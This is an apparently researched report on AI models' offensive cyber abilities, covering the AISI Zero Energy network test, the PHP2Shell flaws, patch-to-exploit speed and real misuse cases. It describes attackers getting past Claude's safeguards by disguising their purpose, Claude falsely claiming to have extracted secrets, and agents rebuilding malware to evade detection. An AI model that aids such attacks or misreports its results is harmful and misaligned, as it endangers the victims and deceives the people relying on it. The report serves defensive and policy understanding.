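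A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even programs with no bugs. Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching, and for numbers with hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can do it in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Security depends on there being no shortcut. If one exists, no patch to the program can remove it, and users have to switch to a different method. Messages that an eavesdropper has already copied remain at risk even after the switch.

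A shortcut can be a great discovery and still be useless to a thief. Suppose an attacker has equipment that performs a billion billion steps per second:

| Steps needed by the best attack | Time required |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | about two weeks |

An advance that cuts an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ makes it 268 million times faster. Cryptographers would treat this as a disaster for the encryption method, even though nobody could yet use the attack to read a single message. A second, smaller advance would bring the attack down to two weeks. Experts therefore abandon a method when its mathematics starts to weaken, without waiting for a practical attack.

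Such a weakness is at level 4 because cryptographers all over the world have tried to break widely used encryption methods, often for decades, and their failure is the main reason to trust these methods. The 2003 flaw in Linux, by comparison, had escaped the reviewers of one program. A model that finds a shortcut for breaking one of these methods has no published answer to copy, and the prevailing expert opinion in its training data is that the method is safe. The discovery would be new and very important, but in principle it could still come from applying a known mathematical tool that nobody had thought to try.

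### The statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a short joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed".

The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, because those methods use different mathematics. The companies also say the discoveries are separate from Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which several of the new standards are based on. Both companies had expected to move to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the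 first half of 2027, and earlier for their most critical systems.

They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

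The US government had already caused confusion on 2 December by issuing two notices that differed in severity. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that in the first, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA issued the second notice alone, calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to encryption that guards sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and that the companies and the government coordinated their later statements to calm people.

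The notices are compatible if the attack is still slow or expensive. Most people's messages lose their value within a few years, but a government may need to keep a secret for decades, and its opponents can afford to store encrypted messages until the attack becomes practical. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, interprets the joint statement similarly, as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent, along with advice to switch sooner.

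The companies could give the public some evidence of an attack without revealing the method. If the attack is practical, outsiders could set a new problem that only someone with the method could solve, then check the answer. This wouldn't work if the time needed for the attack has only fallen from trillions of years to thousands, because nobody could finish it and produce an answer. Other cryptographers will then have to read the argument itself, as they would any mathematical proof.

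If the companies' description is right, the weaknesses are at level 4, but outsiders can't check this from the joint statement. The weaknesses would be the first publicly announced result at that level among the cases here, since Mozilla had seen no new class of flaw and neither autumn software study is known to have produced one. It is much less clear what they show about the models. The companies write that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could mean that a model worked alone from a short request or that a team of cryptographers used one as an assistant. The companies also don't say whether they found the same weakness. If both did, any model of similar strength could probably find it too, and the companies warn that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

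## Zero Energy: a test network with no planted way in

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said how much of the cryptographic work their models did alone. How much humans contributed is clearer in a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, published four days before the companies' joint statement. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help, through weaknesses that nobody had planted.

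### What a network tests that a single exploit doesn't

Someone who writes an exploit for one program already knows what to attack, but an intruder in a company's network has to discover which machines exist, decide which are worth attacking, and use what they find on each one to reach the next. Many attempts lead nowhere, and the intruder has to notice this and go back. An agent that loses track of what it has tried can fail even if it could carry out every step.

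AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* makes the same distinction between testing isolated skills and testing a whole attack. Capture-the-flag tasks test particular skills, whereas a real attack may combine dozens of steps on several machines and take experts hours, days or weeks. A cyber range tests the whole sequence and is much harder to complete. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but it finished the institute's main simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

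A network can also be insecure when every program on it is sound. XBOW, a security firm that tested Mythos Preview, says many vulnerabilities come from how people set systems up, or from interactions between parts that are secure by themselves. An agent can't find these by reading source code. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even in XBOW's tests of flaws that were entirely in the code. Much of its success therefore depended on what it could learn by testing the running system.

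### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

That main simulation, The Last Ones, is an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps.

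A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It may have become only slightly more reliable at each step, without learning any new methods. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10.

It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. The version AISI tested in April got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

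AISI describes these ranges as simulated networks in which experts planted chains of vulnerabilities, and the attacker starts with access to the network. The ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The Last Ones soon became too easy for newer models to be informative. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed it.

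### A network without an intended answer

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months and included threat modelling, in which designers list what an attacker might try and plan a defence against each attack. AISI wanted to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route through such a network when nobody has deliberately left one (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

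The absence of a planted route matters for novelty because designers plant routes using methods they already know. A model that follows such a route has rediscovered the designer's idea, much as the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge rediscovered planted flaws. A model can also assume that a planted route exists and guess what a designer would consider a fair puzzle. Zero Energy's designers had no solution for a model to read or guess. They had tried to close the routes they could think of, so a model that got through had probably found something they had missed.

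In that respect the result resembles the discovery of the 2003 Linux flaw, but Zero Energy had received far less scrutiny. A great many people had reviewed Linux over 23 years, while a small group had worked on Zero Energy for five months and no attacker had ever seriously tested it.

Leaving out the planted route also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. Once one model gets in, its success shows that a route exists, so the other models' failures are some evidence that they were too weak to find or use one.

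### Twelve runs out of twelve

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successes | no successes |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

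Press reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every run succeeded, so this figure doesn't leave out a string of failures, as the $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw does. The typical cost was about three times the lowest. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news explainer, objects that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would time human attackers on the same network.

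Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all twelve runs were on one network, so they don't measure how many other networks of similar quality the same model would compromise. Thesis9 also reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol's gains on recent V8 flaws under looser limits make this a real possibility.

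Even so, the gap between Sol and the Astra models is striking, because they had looked similar on shorter tests. Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra small tasks that each tested a single skill. Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and scored 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a better model to score higher, and a long task with no planted solution can reveal differences that don't show up on short ones.

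AISI had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer. In November 2025 it estimated that models' security abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had already shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate.

The length of the runs is also evidence that LeCun's argument about compounding errors does not apply to agents. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours, and the model must have made many mistakes. It still succeeded in every run it completed, so it evidently used the network's responses to correct itself.

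### Hypotheses, experiments and home-made tools

AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". The models treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses about it, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its ranges before.

AISI's account is more independent than OpenAI's statement that its system used ten new techniques against the Linux kernel, because AISI didn't build the models and has watched many other models attempt its ranges. But AISI was describing how the models went about the task, and good experimental research often finds a familiar kind of flaw. The result therefore fits level 2 best, though it could belong higher, given AISI's remark that the models did more than apply known techniques.

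Part of the change in behaviour may come from the test. A model that can follow a planted route has little need for original research, so earlier models may have had little reason to try it. The models also had no internet access during the runs, so an agent that needed a missing tool had to make it instead of downloading it, which human attackers would usually find a waste of time.

The evidence is also stronger because the Astra models had no internet access. Unlike the GPT-4 agent of 2024, they couldn't look up published exploits. They could use only what they had learned in training and what they discovered on the network.

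Human security researchers also form hypotheses, run experiments and write their own tools, but this is far beyond the average writer of a model's training text. Imitation may also be a poor way to learn it, because published accounts of attacks tend to describe the route that worked and leave out most of the dead ends. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice with dead ends, and in experiments by Zhu, Jin and colleagues it mainly taught much smaller agents to recover from mistakes. The Astra models' persistence would fit that explanation, but the test can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of training on human text.

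### Safeguards off, nobody watching and a head start

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Disabling the safeguards doesn't weaken the evidence about ability, because refusals would only have hidden what the models could do. But the results don't apply to ordinary customers, whose requests go through those safeguards.

A more serious limit is that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage on a live network. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to react. Failed experiments are also likely to set off alarms, so the behaviour that impressed AISI could give an intruder away. Irregular found almost no progress in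 evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% on its tests and Sol scoring 51%.

The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. So the result is not evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also began with access to the network.

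The error may also weaken the claim to novelty. The NCSC reviewed the design, but a design review can't catch a mistake made later, during setup. If the extra access opened a route that the intended design would have blocked, the models exploited that mistake rather than a flaw in the design that experts had approved. They would still have had to work out the rest of the route. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

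Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Its size makes it easier to search, but the lack of cloud systems and users removes some of the usual ways in, such as tricking an employee, so it isn't clear whether a larger network would be harder or easier to attack.

AISI considers the results support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models, a rating that new end-to-end attacks on "hardened targets" can justify. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that such progress changes the risks for every organisation. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed standard. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but had nobody defending it,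 and Irregular's challenges used real software and hardware.

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of skill, because testing a model on a network it defeats every time can't show how much harder a network it could defeat. But the success rate could easily be lower if a security team were defending the same network.

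## The PHP flaws of October 2026: the time between a fix and an attack

AISI built Zero Energy only for testing, so no real company was harmed when the Astra models broke in. PHP, by contrast, is a programming language used by WordPress, Drupal and about 70% of all websites whose server language is known. In August 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found a way to take over servers that run PHP. They kept it secret for two months while others prepared a fix, but attackers were trying to use it before the fix came out.

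The two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that they could let an attacker run code on a web server and take control of it without logging in. They affected every version of PHP released in more than a decade.

### A bug that nobody knew how to exploit

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, when the language had its first outside security audit in several years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why they didn't fix it. Some repairs would have broken existing programs, some might have made servers easier to crash, and others needed changes to many extensions maintained by other people. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. Nobody knew how to use the bug to run code on a server,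 and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

In August 2026 Calif, a security firm in California, examined PHP through an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. Accounts differ on who found the two flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with finding one critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits Wiz, a Google-owned security company, with independently finding both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, credits Calif with both and describes Wiz as one of several organisations that verified them. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the researchers turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

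It is also unclear how much of the exploit the model devised. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, says only that researchers found the bugs "partly with an OpenAI model". People checked the results, and PHP's maintainers led the repairs. The BBC's Joe Tidy, quoted by Tredger (2026) in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, said the earlier researchers had been right to worry but weren't skilled enough to work out an attack without AI. That may be unfair, because the people who maintain a programming language aren't necessarily exploit writers, and nobody has reported that a specialist spent two weeks on the bug in 2024 and failed.

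The case is still useful evidence about originality. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that only a small team of maintainers knew of the bug before it became public, so Sol probably hadn't read about it in training. Even if Calif started from the old bug, there was no known exploit for the model to copy. Wiz's researchers said a working attack needed "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which suggests the attack was difficult but not that the technique was new. The result best fits level 2, with a hard exploit and an uncertain amount of human help.

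### The leak and the emergency patches

The companies involved wanted to release the patches and the news at the same time, because current models can write an exploit quickly once a flaw is known. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that the companies planned to get fixes to the largest web hosts first, so that much of the web would be safe before anyone else heard about the flaws. They set the announcement for 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October.

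| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against one of its honeypots, decoy systems that attract and record attacks |
| 20 October | A pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaked some of the details |
| 21 October, about 2 a.m. | The first of several different exploits reached Amazon's honeypots |
| 21 October, about 2 p.m. | Planned time of the announcement and patches |
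| Within two hours of the announcement | Cloudflare, which protects many websites, had seen hundreds of thousands of attempts |

Some website owners took their sites offline rather than wait for the patches. They included French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre, the University of Vienna, 4chan and the operators of some Wikipedia services. Greig puts the total in the hundreds. Officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider shutting their sites down.

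Installing the fix wasn't simple either. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected version and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). PHP's developers issued fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Anyone on an older version had to upgrade first, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

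The attempt on 17 October came three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, since Calif knew about it in August, but somebody else also knew about it before the public could install a fix.

### Few known victims

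Cloudflare eventually counted millions of attempts. That count is a poor measure of harm, because one automated program can send a huge number of requests, many of them to servers that are already patched or don't run PHP. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, notes that an early report by the security firm WatchTowr described attacks but didn't establish how many organisations had been compromised. Two days after the patches, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, wrote that the attackers had "limited success".

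The most serious report of actual damage came a week after the patches. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government, in attacks on targets in four countries. A firewall's owner may not know that it contains PHP. The breach could be serious for its victims, but it is far from the wave of hacked websites that many people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* made the same distinction in late October. The headline on Ferreira's article of 4 November said that the exploit "ravages servers", a much stronger claim than the other reports support.

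By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security world had overreacted. The low number of known victims can't settle this, because a successful emergency response would also leave few victims. The count could also still rise, since intruders who stay quiet may go unnoticed for a long time. Whittaker thinks that distributing fixes in advance probably protected many servers, and that the flaws were hard enough to exploit that most attackers were slowed down. Krazit is harsher about the secrecy, which he thinks broke down at the crucial moment. Both descriptions are fair, because the secret held for most of two months, long enough to prepare the biggest hosts, but failed on the last day.

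### Why a patch helps attackers too

A patch has to change the faulty part of the program, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. In the museum example from the beginning, when the museum replaces the latch on its service door, any thief who notices learns that the old latch was bad and can try the same door at other museums that still use that latch.

Attackers have always done this, but it used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. All three examples come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues,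 2026), an Anthropic study published in June that measured how much faster a model could do the work.

The study used recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had no internet access. It received the kind of information an attacker could get from the patch, and it had to trigger the flaw, then turn it into an exploit.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
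|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Time to trigger the first | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to trigger the last | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Flaws fully exploited | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Time to finish the last exploit | about 12 hours | about 5.7 hours |

The last of the Windows times comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. A full Firefox exploit ran code the model chose, and a full Windows exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The model had no Windows source code, and all the Windows flaws became public after its training data ended.

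These times are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. They apply to an attacker who works on all the flaws at once, and working through them one at a time would take longer. Mythos Preview's success rates are still impressive, and much better than those of Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws but exploited only two, and it triggered 15 of the Windows flaws but exploited none. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In 50 attempts at triggering each Firefox flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

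The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their own results are less dramatic than that, since the $15,700 covered only 8 of 21 flaws, and Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public. But an attacker doesn't need to exploit everything. Suppose an update fixes ten similar flaws and the model has an independent 38% chance of exploiting each one. The chance that it exploits at least one is

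1 − 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The 59 days before WannaCry also aren't directly comparable with the hours the model took. WannaCry was a complete attack on real organisations, while the model only had to build an exploit on a test machine. A real attacker must also find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. An attacker using the Firefox exploits, which were built against the JavaScript engine alone, would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits require an existing account on the machine.

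### Two waits before a machine is safe

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is unusually quick to update. But its developers work in public, so a fix is visible in the source code before it reaches users. The median delay for the patches in the study was 19 days. One fix appeared 18 days before the corrected version of Firefox was released, and Mythos Preview had its first exploit less than an hour after starting from that fix. Even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed during those 18 days.

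The second wait is between the release of a patch and its installation. A Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of its enrolled machines, and on day 11 it forces a restart on any that haven't restarted. Axios points out that companies often need to test a patch before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Factory controllers and medical devices can wait much longer, because they may have fixed maintenance dates or depend on the manufacturer for every update.

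To help its customers choose, Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited. It had given 14 of the 21 Windows flaws one of its two lowest ratings, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Triggering a flaw isn't the same as exploiting it, so most of these results don't show that the ratings were wrong. But at least one rating was wrong, because the model gained full control through a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". PHP's developers had made a similar judgement in 2024, when they put off a repair partly because nobody knew how to use the bug to run code. Such judgements depend on who is likely to attempt an exploit, and an attempt costs much less with a model than with an expert.

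### A tool for turning patches into exploits

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November, Google found an AI framework built to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. Anthropic had set its model the same task in June. That article's description of the framework doesn't establish how well it worked or whether anyone used it to break into a system. There is also no public evidence that AI wrote the exploits used in the PHP attacks. New exploits appeared within hours of the patches, but by then security researchers were publishing their own, which attackers could have copied.

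Still, it makes sense for attackers to build such a tool. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, whereas the criminals behind the first known zero-day exploit built with AI needed a flaw that nobody had reported. An exploit built from a patch is at level 1 on the scale of novelty, but it can do as much damage on an unpatched machine as one that uses a new technique.

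The imitation argument is therefore not very reassuring. Even if models could only repeat methods that specialists had already published, they could apply those methods to each month's patches faster than people can install the patches. The amount of harm depends mostly on speed, price and the number of unpatched machines.

### What defenders can speed up

Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which shortens the first wait. Microsoft can already send its most urgent fixes between monthly updates, and some of them don't need a restart. Both practices help, but an attacker who needs only hours can still strike before the next weekly update. Xiao and colleagues think a more durable solution would be to have fewer flaws to patch, by rewriting important components in languages that prevent memory mistakes and adding mitigations that block whole types of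 exploit.

Another approach is to distribute the fix before attackers know there is one, as the companies tried to do with PHP. Telling the largest hosts early protects the most machines, but each additional organisation that knows could leak the information. The day after the PHP patches, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used the PHP experience to draw up a five-stage plan for flaws found by AI. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who is told first.

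AI can also write the repairs. OpenAI said in June that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes using models to generate patches for browsers, network equipment and operating systems, and the company later added draft patches for hundreds of Linux flaws. Mierczuk and colleagues' tests of such repairs give reason for caution. A bad emergency patch may be worse than none if it reveals the flaw's location to attackers without removing the flaw.

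In 2024, the PHP security team had several possible repairs but couldn't decide whose programs to risk breaking, so writing the code wasn't the main obstacle. A model can draft each option and perhaps test it on thousands of existing programs, but someone still has to choose and take responsibility for the result. The AI-assisted exploit helped by showing that the bug was dangerous, and a repair that had stalled for two years was ready about two months later.

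Maintainers' time is harder to increase. Whittaker says that bug reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. OpenAI says that engineers in its programme check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help to write the patch and its tests. This reduces the load, but maintainers must still understand a change before they accept it into software that most of the web uses. The PHP Foundation called its two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that depend on the language to pay for its security (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). That money could fund more patch reviewers, but it wouldn't update the many servers that still run versions of PHP too old to receive patches.

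## Misuse so far, and who can reach these abilities

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the exploits used against PHP. The evidence is better for several other attacks, either because an AI company could read what the attackers had asked its model to do or because the attackers left their own records exposed. Some of these attacks did serious damage, but most of that damage didn't depend on a new exploit.

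### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. In the ten days after noticing the activity, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified the organisations affected.

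People chose the targets and built the scaffold, and they got past Claude's safeguards by hiding the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the targets' systems, picked out the most valuable databases, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

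That percentage is hard to interpret, because Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it measured it. An agent that sends thousands of requests will do most of the work by almost any count of actions, even if a few human decisions determine whether the attack succeeds. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second.

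Claude sometimes invented login details, or claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The second mistake is more serious for an attacker. An invented password fails as soon as the agent tries it, but no automatic test shows whether a document is secret, so somebody has to read it.

The training company AI CERTs reports that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Their caution is reasonable, since Anthropic held the main records, named no victims in its announcement, and used the case to recommend AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, which a company has little reason to invent.

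The campaign is good evidence that a model can carry out long stretches of a real attack. It provides almost no evidence about whether models can go beyond published methods, because the announcement describes no previously unknown flaw and no new technique.

### The zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI

The first public case of attackers using AI to build a zero-day exploit came in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many victims at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many services require after a password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which has patched it.

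Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The exploit contained a lot of explanatory text, tidy, textbook-style formatting, and a made-up severity score. The score is the strongest sign of AI use, because an unreported flaw has no official score and a criminal writing code by hand would have little reason to invent one.

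These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since someone could have found it alone and then asked a model to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The developer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own login rules. Fuzzers tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, whereas a model can compare what the code does with what the developer evidently intended. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but people also find logic errors by reading code.

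Nobody has reported any victims. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it. The exploit required a valid username and password, so it could only have been one part of a break-in. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, but Google says only that it "believes" the exploit was developed with AI. The flaw is at level 2 because it was unknown but of a familiar kind.

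The same report contains evidence that attackers still rely on human knowledge. Some were experimenting with more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform gathered between 2010 and 2016, to make a model examine code more like an expert. A group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. This is level 1 work, but Google Threat Intelligence Group says managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

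### Agents that found an unknown flaw and used it

A case from September 2026 is stronger evidence of both discovery and harm. Attackers used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans. They then took complete control of a university's server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Amazon.

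Amazon learned AI's role from the agents' own records rather than guessing it from the style of the code. The attackers had left their agents' control panel on the internet without a password, and it contained the agents' instructions and a history of what they had done. The operator had chosen the targets and the goal but left the methods to the agents. Amazon links the campaign to China with moderate confidence but hasn't tied it to a named group or a government. It also suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that the attackers broke into a second university network in the same way.

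The agents were able to write files to the server in about 11 minutes. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that this followed a day of failed attempts and that complete control came only in a later session. The 11-minute figure excludes most of the effort, as does the $50 figure for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

The target was also much easier than a browser or an operating system kernel. MONAI Label requires no login by default, and its newest release dates from 2024. The flaw was a path traversal, which is a common type. This is a clear level 2 result, but the flaw had probably survived because few people had looked for it. The case was still serious for the victim and other users. The official record rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit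 MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed it as exploited. The developers corrected the source code on 19 October, but a month later they still hadn't released a fixed version for users to install.

### Large thefts with familiar methods

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that AI poses a greater risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by writing exploits in bulk, which commentators focus on too much.

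Its most elaborate case is an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. They also used agents to check whether security products had detected their malicious software, and to alter and rebuild it until the products no longer did. Defenders used to set attackers back each time they learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic argues that such automation could reverse that advantage, because attackers may now be able to change a tool faster than defenders can learn to recognise it.

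In another set of cases, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a different software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one stage of that attack, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access credentials in about 34 hours. The group got much of its initial access without an exploit, by using passwords and keys that developers had left in published apps and code.

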